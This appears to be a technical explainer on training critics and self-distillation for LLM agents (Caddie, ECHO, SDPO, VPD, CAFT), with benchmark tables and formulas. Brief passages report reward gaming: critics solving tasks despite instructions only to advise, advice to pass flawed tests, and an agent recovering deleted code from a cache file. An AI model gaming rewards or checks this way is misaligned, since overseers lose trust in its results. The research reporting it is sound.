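Raw test results added only about one percentage point. The model did much better when it first turned the results into a critique, and the fully trained critic did equally well without them. After the first training stage, the critic fixed more programs but broke nearly as many as it fixed. Reinforcement learning brought most of the gain, largely because the critic then broke fewer correct programs. Extra attempts alone don't explain this gain, because only the last program counts, and replacing every first draft with a fresh one would leave the average at 7.88%.

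The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.61% to 23.03% on CodeContests. But on the more recent problems in LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gained more from the untrained critic (from 32.32% to 35.36%) than from the trained one (to 33.39%).

### How Caddie works

CTRL's critic comments on finished programs. An agent may need advice much earlier, before it spends 20 steps on a wrong idea. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, describe Caddie, a critic that learns to advise an agent during a task. Training repeats five steps:

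1. A frozen agent, whose parameters never change, starts a task and stops after a randomly chosen number of steps, at most ten.
2. The critic reads the record so far and writes several independent critiques, each with a short analysis and advice on what to do next.
3. For each critique, the training program restores the same situation, adds the critique to the agent's context and lets the agent continue to the end. It can do this several times per critique.
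4. The critique's reward is the average final result of those continuations.
5. The program compares the rewards within the group and updates the critic.

If a critique is followed by N continuations with results r1 to rN, each 1 for success or 0 for failure, its reward is

R = (r1 + r2 + … + rN) / N

and its advantage is

A = (R - μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This is the GRPO formula with critiques in place of attempts.

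For example, suppose an agent has to name the country where a film's director was born. It has found the director's name and nothing else. The critic writes four critiques, and the agent continues twice after each. (The critiques and results are invented.)

| Critique | Results | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Search for the director's birthplace before you answer" | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| "Check whether the evidence is complete" | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
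| "Search for other films by this director" | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "You have enough evidence, so answer now" | 0, 0 | 0 | -1.41 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354. Training makes the first critique more likely and the last one less likely. All four critiques start from the same point, so the question's difficulty can't explain the differences between them, but luck can. The second critique is probably better than the third, but two continuations are too few to show it.

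The main experiments used 16 critiques and one continuation of each, so bad advice sometimes earned the full reward by luck. Five continuations per critique made progress smoother but led to similar final results and required five times as many agent runs.

The formula compares critiques only with each other, not with giving no advice, so if all the advice at some point does harm, training still reinforces the least harmful. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's success rate without advice. In a single run, evaluated on 20 tasks, the critic trained this way improved faster at first but later fell behind. That isn't enough evidence to choose between the two methods.

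After training, the agent decides when to consult the critic, which it can call as a tool up to three times per task. The agent gets general feedback on its work so far but can't ask a specific question.

### Results with the original agent

The researchers trained separate critics for three settings. In the first two, the agent answers questions from MuSiQue that require combining two to four facts, searching 20 attached passages in one setting and Wikipedia in the other. The third is ALFWorld, a text-based game in which the agent does household chores, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. Both critic and agent started as Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For comparison, the researchers also prompted Qwen3-4B without critic training and Kimi K3, a larger model from Moonshot AI, to act as critics.

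| Critic | MuSiQue, attached passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

Each figure is an average over eight attempts at 200 questions or 134 games, with a standard error of about two to three points. The gains with attached passages and in ALFWorld are therefore clear, but Caddie's lead over Kimi K3 on Wikipedia could be chance. Getting comments from a second model explains only part of the improvement, as the results with untrained critics show. The ALFWorld critic also had to generalize a little, because it trained on only three of the six kinds of chore in the test.

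### Larger agents and customer service

The critics trained with Qwen3-4B also helped agents that were not used in their training. With attached passages, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 28.44% to 41.63%, Qwen3.8-27B from 46.63% to 55.94%, and Kimi K3 from 38.56% to 51.00%. With Wikipedia, the gains were only 0.8 to 6.2 points.

Kimi K3 did worse than Qwen3.8-27B on this benchmark, so the benchmark may partly reward habits that have little to do with general ability. For instance, an answer has to match a reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. A critic trained against this check could be teaching the agent to match the reference wording as well as to search better.

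τ³-bench is a stronger test of transfer. The agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or airline, follows the company's rules and changes its records. The critic trained on Wikipedia questions raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.31% to 58.12% on shop tasks and from 74.38% to 78.12% on airline tasks. Qwen3-4B gained 4 points on shop tasks and 6 on airline tasks. These results are promising but rest on only 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks. The published error margins reflect variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, but not how much the results might change with different tasks.

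Critics also lowered success in several cases:

- The critic trained on attached passages reduced Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive, a set of web research questions, from 48.83% to 44.53%.
- Kimi K3's advice reduced Qwen3.8-27B's success on the airline tasks from 74.38% to 62.50%. On MuSiQue with attached passages, it reduced Kimi K3's own success from 38.56% to 30.19%.
- Agent-RRM, an earlier critic trained on another model's critiques and scores, reduced Qwen3.8-27B's success on the airline tasks to 49.38%.

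The timing of the advice also matters. In a separate test on attached passages, Qwen3-4B succeeded 30.88% of the time when it received Caddie's advice at step 4, but only 17.75% when it received it at step 3. That is lower than the 21.56% it achieved without advice in the main experiment.

Some of these differences may arise because agents need different advice. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and did better when the critic suggested a specific search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and did better when the critic told it to answer. But the agents chose when to call the critic, so these patterns don't prove that the advice caused the improvement.

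### When the critic solves the task itself

Suppose the agent must write `parse_duration` from scratch, in one go and without tools. The critic then has the same information as the agent. General advice might raise the agent's success rate to 70%, while a complete and correct function for the agent to copy would raise it to 100%. Since the critic is rewarded when the agent succeeds, training favours critics that write the function themselves.

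When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on mathematics problems, the critic increasingly supplied solutions for the agent to follow after a few hundred training steps. This can raise the success rate, but the critic is then solving the problems itself, and it may be of little help to an agent that is already better at solving them.

The shortcut is harder to take when the agent still has to search or act, because the critic doesn't have those results yet. Late in a task, however, most of the evidence is already in the record. The researchers' examples include a DeepDive question where Caddie's advice contained the exact title the agent should answer with, and a shop task where it gave the function to call and the item number to use. The critic's instructions were to advise the agent without completing the task, but the reward depended only on the final result.

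### Critics for coding agents

Caddie has not been tested on software projects. Training it there would take a lot of computing resources, because every continuation needs its own copy of the files and running processes. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training a small coding critic without using task results. Claude Opus 4.6 read unfinished attempts at 500 programming tasks and wrote critiques, which the small critic learned to imitate. The small critic then wrote ten critiques at each of many points in task attempts, and an LLM judge picked the best and worst by how correct and clear their guidance was. A second round of training made the small critic more likely to produce the preferred critiques.

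In use, the critic comments every five or ten steps. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and gives a sentence or two of general guidance. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with a 4-billion-parameter critic.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
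| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

With the better of the two trained critics, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains ranged from 5.6 to 16.0 points. All of these agents are weak by the standards of late 2026, and some of the improvement came simply from submitting a patch more often. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted one in only 36.0% of tasks by itself, compared with 79.2% with the trained critic, whose instructions included a reminder to recommend submission when time was running out. A plain reminder might have achieved part of this increase. But the critic evidently also helped GPT-OSS-120B find the right files. That agent already submitted patches in 95.2% of tasks, and the critic raised the share of patches that changed at least one of the right files from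 57.4% to 75.8%.

Gandhi and colleagues also measured how often agents copied their critic's code. With Claude Opus 4.6 itself as the critic, Qwen3-32B fixed 40.6% of the bugs when Claude could give detailed advice and 26.8% when it could give only general guidance. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks with detailed advice, more than 30% of the submitted lines came straight from Claude. With general guidance, this happened once. Much of the apparent benefit of detailed advice therefore came from Claude writing the code.

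*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trained an adviser on the results of software tasks, but ran each attempt from the start instead of restoring it midway. The adviser gave advice every five steps, and its reward depended on whether the agent fixed the bug and how many steps it took. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2% of the 49 test bugs, in 19.1 steps on average. With an untrained adviser, it needed only 13.7 steps, but its success rate fell to 52.6%. With the trained adviser, it fixed 61.2% again, in 14.4 steps. The trained adviser also saved the stronger Gemini 3 Pro about five steps per task, without changing how many bugs it fixed.

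### Changing the agent's own weights

CTRL, Caddie and the two advisers for coding agents advise the agent at run time. They leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, so the agent performs no better once the critic is removed. Developers have usually used human feedback to change the model itself, so these results are only indirect evidence on whether critics can replace it for that purpose.

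Polezhaev and colleagues did train an agent's weights in one experiment, but without a critic. They trained Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, then froze its weights and added critics.

| Agent and critic | Attached passages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no critic | 21.56% | 10.38% |
| Trained agent, no critic | 49.69% | 19.69% |
| Trained agent, critic trained with the original agent | 51.69% | 24.44% |
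| Trained agent, critic trained with the trained agent | 63.56% | 23.38% |

Changing the agent's weights raised the score from 21.56% to 49.69%, and advice at run time raised it to 63.56%. The older critic had added 25 points for the original agent but only two for the trained one, probably because the trained agent no longer made many of the mistakes that this critic had learned to correct. Neither the agent nor the newer critic had been trained on Wikipedia, and there the older critic did as well as the newer one.

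This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a critic while the agent is still learning. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with ECHO, which trains the agent and the critic together. The agent attempts a task and receives a score. The critic reads the attempt, the score and the scoring rules, and writes eight critiques. The agent then restarts the task eight times, each time with a different critique added to its instructions. ECHO uses the new scores to update both models, so it does change the agent's weights.

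ECHO gives the critic more credit for improving an attempt that was already good. With scores between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

ln((1.1 - score before) / (1.1 - score after))

The critic's reward is 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. Li and colleagues reasoned that the last faults are the hardest to find, and that a critic would neglect them if it were rewarded equally for both improvements. Without this adjustment, scores fell by 3 to 4 points in the two environments that give partial credit.

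The following results are for Qwen3-4B in a simulated online shop (WebShop), ALFWorld, simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and a search task (DeepSearch).

| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

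In two of the four environments, training with a frozen critic was worse than training with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to stale advice, but the frozen critic seems to have been the untrained starting model, so its advice may have been poor from the start. Comparing Caddie's older and newer critics gives better evidence of staleness, since both had been trained.

The researchers checked that the critiques added more than a second try. Late in training on WebShop, a new attempt with a critique scored 7.54 points more than the first attempt on average, while one without a critique scored 0.23 more. The critiques also became more specific during training on WebShop, where the share that gave only broad guidance fell from 62% to 9%, as classified by another model. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO. The paper doesn't state whether the agent still received critiques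 in the final tests, so it is unclear how much of ECHO's lead the agent would keep without them.

### What people still supplied

Caddie and ECHO needed no human ratings of critiques and no examples of good advice. They took over much of the explaining of what an agent is doing wrong. But none of these studies compared the critics with human advisers, so they don't show whether a person reading the same record would have given better advice.

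People still supplied the tasks and the final check of success. MuSiQue comes with reference answers, ALFWorld with rules for deciding when a chore is done, and the contest problems used in CTRL with unit tests. Xie and colleagues had to clean the programming problems first, keeping 18,820 of 26,443 after removing malformed tests, duplicates and problems that overlapped with their benchmarks.

Flaws in the check also affect a critic trained on results, because advice to write a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem earns the full reward. Li and colleagues warn that a critic trained on a flawed reward may learn to exploit the evaluator, and that the agent may then learn to do the same.

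## SDPO: turning error messages into changes to the model

ECHO changes the agent's weights, but it needs a second model to write the critiques. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduce Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which needs no second model. A language model can often identify what is wrong with its program after reading the error message. SDPO trains this hindsight into the model's weights, so that next time the model should avoid the mistake without the message.

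### How the model re-scores its own attempt

Distillation usually trains a small model, the student, to imitate the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In SDPO, the student and the teacher are the same model with different prompts. The student sees only the task, and the teacher also sees the feedback. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes several programs for a problem.
2. A sandbox runs the tests and returns a message for each failure, such as "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the crash.
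3. The training program adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model re-scores its original attempt. At every position, it calculates how likely each possible next token now is. It doesn't write a new program.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

In one of the researchers' examples, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model re-scored its answer with this feedback, the probabilities changed mainly where the range ends, although nobody had shown it a correct function.

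Let p_t(v) be the student's probability for token v at position t, and q_t(v) the teacher's. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × ln(p_t(v) / q_t(v))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. Training treats q as fixed, because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

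Reducing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each possible token:

A_t(v) = ln(q_t(v) / p_t(v))

Suppose the model writes `parse_duration` from scratch and returns the total without checking for unknown units. The tests report that "5x" should have raised an error but returned 0. The table uses invented numbers to show how this message might change three probabilities. It also shows GRPO's advantages for a group in which one attempt in four succeeded.

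| Token | Probability without the message | Probability with the message | SDPO's advantage | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, which the model wrote too early | 0.6 | 0.1 | -1.79 | -0.25 |
| `if`, which would have begun a check at that point | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.25 | None |
| `parse_duration` in the first line, which was correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | -0.25 |

SDPO changes only the place where the error message makes a difference, whereas GRPO penalizes every token equally. SDPO also makes `if` more likely, although the model never wrote it, and can learn from the messages even when all four attempts fail. Re-scoring takes little time because the model can process all the positions at once.

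However, the loss contains no reward. The test results affect training only by determining what text the teacher receives. If the model misunderstands an error message, training moves it toward the misunderstanding. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the reward, whereas GRPO's are unbiased but noisier.

The teacher can also drift as the model changes. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 49.3% when the teacher used a moving average of the student's weights, which changes more slowly, and 48.8% when the teacher kept the original weights.

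### Results with and without error messages

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the 131 programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. After 80 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs.

Part of this gain came from the feedback itself and part from applying it to individual tokens. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per program, the method still beat GRPO, but by less.

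If another of the model's attempts at the same problem passed, the teacher's standard prompt includes that program. Otherwise, it includes the error message. The researchers also tried other combinations of feedback.

| What the teacher saw | Accuracy after SDPO training |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful programs | 42.6% |
| Both kinds of feedback | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program in the prompt | 44.5% |

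These runs lasted 60 steps, so the comparison with GRPO's 41.2% after 80 steps is approximate. But with error messages alone, SDPO seems to have done about as well as GRPO, and its clear lead depended on also using successful programs. Including the failed program in the prompt made the teacher too likely to repeat it.

SDPO can also work when the environment only reports whether an answer is right. For a failed attempt, the teacher receives a successful attempt at the same question. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on four sets of science questions and a set of tool-use tasks. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. With Olmo3-7B-Instruct, SDPO scored 80.0% on chemistry and GRPO 56.7%, but GRPO was about three points ahead on biology with both models.

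In a third experiment, the model kept training on a single hard problem until it found a solution. The researchers picked nine problems on which the original model had less than a 3% chance of producing a correct program in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the model read feedback on its earlier attempts.

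SDPO reached a 22% chance of success with about a third as many attempts as the other methods. The saving was much smaller on average, with SDPO taking 1,739 attempts and independent sampling 2,180, when each unsolved problem is counted as 2,750 attempts. The researchers excluded problems that none of the methods solved.

The SDPO paper reports two main limits. Weaker models are worse at using feedback, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. SDPO also depends on the quality of the feedback, so uninformative or misleading messages may teach the model nothing useful. The paper suggests SDPO for agents that work over many steps, but its experiments cover only single answers.

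### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

A more serious weakness of the LiveCodeBench experiment is that the researchers measured SDPO's and GRPO's accuracy on the same 131 problems they used for training. Training used only half of each problem's tests, but that can be enough for a model to learn the solution. Both methods had this advantage, so comparing them is still fair, but it is unfair to compare SDPO's accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, as Hübotter and colleagues also do.

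Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, training on half of the problems and testing on the other half. The table shows the percentage-point change in scores after 200 steps.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | -2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | -0.5 | +4.9 |
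| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | -9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they practised on. It also reduced the variety of their solutions to those problems more than GRPO did, which is consistent with memorization. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's lead on the training problems after 80 steps, the length of the original runs. With longer training, GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen3 models but not on Olmo.

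Only about 65 problems were available for training. SDPO might overfit less with thousands, but GRPO improved on new problems after training on the same 65.

SDPO's science results held up better on new questions from the subject used in training than on other subjects. Averaged over the four sciences and tool use, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. But after training on one science, SDPO lowered the average score on the other four sets by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of models that train on one kind of data after another, also found that GRPO generalized better and that SDPO got worse when the data changed.

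In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) reran the original LiveCodeBench comparison without separating the problems. SDPO scored 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%, a gap of 1.7 points, compared with 7.6 in the original. SDPO's result was therefore fairly reproducible, but much of its original lead may have come from a weaker run of GRPO.

### Confidence without the knowledge behind it

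SDPO makes answers much shorter. In the original science and tool-use experiments, they averaged less than a third the length of GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues saw this as a gain in efficiency. In one chemistry example, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times and reached the wrong answer after 5,549 tokens, while the one trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764.

In mathematics, though, the hesitation can be useful. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems, with and without a full solution in its prompt. Adding the solution cut the average length of its answers from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and the average number of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" from 182.5 to 8.8.

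The researchers then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers of the first kind and another on 800 correct answers of the second kind. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%. Since all the training answers were correct, the second copy's large drop came from how its answers were written. A model that has read the solution doesn't need to consider alternatives or check for mistakes, so it writes confidently. The student learns to imitate that confidence but still has to find the solution itself.

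SDPO also did harm when the teacher saw full solutions. The model's AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when Kim and colleagues removed the detailed reasoning from the solutions and left only the final write-up. This suggests that error messages, which reveal less than a solution, may do less damage, but the experiments did not test them.

Other researchers report similar failures. *STEPS* (2026) tested more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant on long mathematical reasoning, and found that accuracy fell and answers got shorter. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO reduced the score of a base model, one not trained to follow instructions, to 0 within 20 steps. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review self-distillation in mathematics and treat collapse, a progressive narrowing of the ways a model can reason, as its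 main failure.

Giving SDPO's teacher error messages from unrelated programs could also test whether it uses the messages at all. Adhinarta and colleagues ran a similar test on a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher reads a reference solution. Both teacher and student were Qwen3-8B, with the teacher set to reason at length before answering and the student set to answer directly. Training raised the student's average score on three mathematics contests from 19.3% to 33.1%. When the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, the student reached 33.2%, and when the teacher saw no solution, it reached 44.6%. The student had learned to reason at length, and the solutions had contributed nothing to its improvement.

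One possible compromise is to use self-distillation only where GRPO provides no learning signal. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the teacher for groups in which every attempt fails and GRPO for groups with mixed results. Self-distillation therefore has most of its effect early in training, and the model gradually learns more from the reward. On science questions, this led to higher final accuracy than SDPO alone.

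### Hints in the training of Composer 2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has already used a version of this idea to train its latest coding agent, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). Composer's trajectories can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one mistake hardly affects the final reward.

For example, the agent might call a tool that doesn't exist. It receives the message "Tool not found", tries something else and then makes hundreds of valid calls. During training, Cursor adds a short hint to the context of the faulty turn, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by a list. With the hint, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a suitable tool a higher one. For that turn only, training moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint. The usual reward still applies to the whole trajectory.

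Composer's method might avoid some of SDPO's problems because it corrects one turn instead of re-scoring the whole attempt, and it keeps the reward as a second source of information. According to TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs*, Cursor's post cites two papers on self-distillation as background.

Cursor doesn't disclose whether people, fixed rules or another model write the hints, or how it chooses which turns to correct. A simple program could produce the list of tools. But Cursor also used hints to improve the model's coding style and communication, and someone had to decide what counts as good in those areas. If people wrote those hints, the method would be a new way to use human feedback rather than a replacement for it.

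The post also doesn't compare training with and without hints. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, describes Composer 2.5 as a cheaper rival to GPT-5.5 in coding, but the hints may explain little of that, because Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In some of these tasks, the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a working project, and the project's tests checked the result. In one case, Composer recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Hints can correct this kind of mistake only once it has been found, and Cursor used automated monitoring tools to find such cases.

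### Training the teacher as well

SDPO never trains the teacher to use feedback well. Li and colleagues at Salesforce address this with variational policy distillation (VPD), which they published in May 2026. VPD alternates between two kinds of update. The student's update is the same as in SDPO. The teacher's update uses the test results to check whether the feedback makes the right attempts more likely. It gives each attempt y the score

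s(y) = 0.1 × ln(probability of y with the feedback / probability of y without it)

The logarithm is the sum of SDPO's advantages for the tokens in the attempt. Training raises this score for successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones, so the test results now influence the teacher directly. The student and teacher still share one set of weights, and the teacher gets one update for every five student updates. In the LiveCodeBench run, the gap between the teacher's scores for correct and incorrect programs shrank under SDPO but grew under VPD. VPD reached 49.6%, about two points more than SDPO, but it was again tested on problems it had trained on.

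Li and colleagues also had the model critique its own failures on multiple-choice science questions. They gave it the question, its failed attempt and the letter of the correct answer, and told it not to simply state the answer. The model then wrote two or three sentences about the misunderstanding that had led to the error. The teacher was given this critique when it re-scored the attempt. In the table, "successful attempt" means that the teacher was instead given one of the model's other attempts at the same question.

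| Training method and feedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| SDPO, successful attempt | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| SDPO, self-critique | 67.5% | 74.9% |
| VPD, successful attempt | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| VPD, self-critique | 72.0% | 78.1% |

Self-critiques worked about as well as successful attempts, and they are available even when every attempt fails. Training the teacher mattered more than the kind of feedback, but it increased running time by 30% to 55% compared with SDPO.

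VPD delayed the collapse of self-distillation in mathematics and with base models, but GRPO still did better in the end. On science questions, for example, a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 74.5% with GRPO and 64.0% with VPD.

The self-critiques also differ from the unaided self-repair that worked poorly in 2023, because the model knew the correct answer when it wrote them. The questions came with answers, so no human had to explain the mistakes. But a critique can reveal the right option without naming it, for instance by ruling out the other three. Li and colleagues did not test a teacher that saw only the correct letter, so it is unclear how much the student gained from the explanation and how much from the answer.

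## CAFT: critiques from a critic that sees the reference answers

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how much an agent gains from an explanation of its mistake and how much of that gain depends on the critic knowing the answer. Its method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), trains an agent on critiques of its own mistakes, written by a critic that sees the reference answers. Unlike Caddie, which advises an agent at run time, CAFT changes the agent's weights, so the agent works without the critic after training.

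The researchers, most of them at the bank Capital One, used two environments, WebShop and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. τ²-bench is an earlier version of τ³-bench, the test with simulated customers used for Caddie.

### One booking, step by step

The agent first attempts each training task 16 times. The critic, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, then reviews the attempts one step at a time. For each mistake, it writes one sentence of explanation and the exact action the agent should have taken.

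In an invented example, a customer asks for a flight from Boston to Denver on 14 June. The airline's policy tells agents to ask about checked bags before booking. This customer has two but will mention them only if asked. The agent books the right flight without bags. The critic sees that the reference booking has two bags and writes, "I booked the flight without asking about checked bags. Instead: How many bags would you like to check?" The critic writes in the first person because the agent will learn to produce these words itself.

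The training program keeps the mistaken booking in the record and adds a message that a coach has flagged the last action. It then trains the agent to respond with the critique and the correction. To find out which part matters, Zeng and colleagues also trained agents on only some of this material.

| Training method | What the agent reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | The conversation before the booking | The question about bags |
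| Corrections only | The conversation, the booking and the flag | The question about bags |
| Critiques only | The conversation, the booking and the flag | The explanation |
| CAFT | The conversation, the booking and the flag | The explanation, then the question |

The agent also trains on its own correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. If p is the probability that the agent gives to the text it should write, the loss is

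L = -Σ w × ln(p)

where w is 1 for mistakes and 0.1 for correct steps. The correct steps keep the agent from forgetting how to behave when nobody has flagged anything. When the researchers left them out, one agent's success rate on τ²-bench was 53.2% instead of 60.3%. During testing there are no flags, and nobody asks the agent to criticize itself.

### Explanations and corrected actions

Four agents each trained in both environments, which gives eight comparisons. All the methods used the same attempts and the same critic's annotations. The table shows success rates on new tasks for three of the eight.

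| Agent and environment | Untrained | Action distillation | Corrections only | Critiques only | CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-bench | 24.5% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-bench | 42.4% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3% | 31.6% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

CAFT beat action distillation in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 percentage points (written as 8.4% in the paper). Much of that average comes from CAFT's 27-point lead with Nemotron on WebShop, and the other seven leads average 5.6 points. Critiques alone also beat corrections alone every time, by an average of 5.0 points, or 3.1 without Nemotron on WebShop. Adding the corrected action to the critique improved results by about two more points.

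The τ²-bench test had only 60 tasks and the WebShop test 100, so any single gap of two or three points could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for eight results in the same direction. On τ²-bench, Gemma 4 31B also played the customer and judged whether the agent had given the customer the required information, which might favour agents trained on Gemma's writing. But the critiques also helped on WebShop, which uses fixed scoring rules.

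The critiques can hint at the correct action. For example, "I booked the flight without asking about checked bags" all but states that the agent should have asked about them. It is therefore fair to conclude that these agents learned more from a sentence that included the reason than from the action alone. Zeng and colleagues have no theory of why learning to explain a mistake makes an agent less likely to make it.

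### Copying the critic's own attempts

Gemma 4 31B started out better than the three smaller agents in both environments, so the smaller agents could also learn by imitating its attempts. On τ²-bench, imitation worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models (50.4% and 53.8%, against 46.6% and 52.1%) but worse for Nemotron (53.3% against 60.3%). An equal mixture of imitation and CAFT raised the two Gemma models to 53.7% and 60.1% but did not help Nemotron.

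On WebShop, imitation lowered the three agents' success rates to between 15.0% and 19.1%, well below where they had started. In their failed attempts, the agents typically kept searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Gemma, the model they imitated, succeeded 53.1% of the time, so copying it shouldn't have to do this much harm. The failure may partly reflect how the researchers trained this baseline.

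CAFT also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, at least for Nemotron on τ²-bench, the only case tested. After 300 steps of GRPO, the agent first trained with CAFT was about five points ahead on new tasks. The agent first trained to imitate Gemma earned higher rewards during GRPO than the one that started untrained, but did no better on new tasks.

### What the critic knew

On τ²-bench, the critic's privileged information consisted mainly of the reference actions (the database changes and other steps of a correct solution), the hidden scenario that specifies what the simulated customer should want and say, and the grading criteria. On WebShop, it was the target product with its required features and price limit.

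Zeng and colleagues removed this information on τ²-bench and had the same critic annotate the same attempts again. Separately, they replaced the critic's detailed instructions, which described the kinds of mistake to look for, with little more than the question "Was the step a mistake?"

| What the critic received | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information, detailed instructions | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
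| Privileged information, brief instructions | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Brief instructions only | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| No critic (untrained agent) | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |

Removing the privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, and simplifying the instructions lowered them by 2.7. Without the answers, the critic still had the company's policy and the conversation, and CAFT kept about half of its gain over the untrained agents. But the average, 45.5%, was no better than the 45.9% that the same three agents reached through action distillation with a privileged critic, so losing the answers cancelled out the whole benefit of the explanations.

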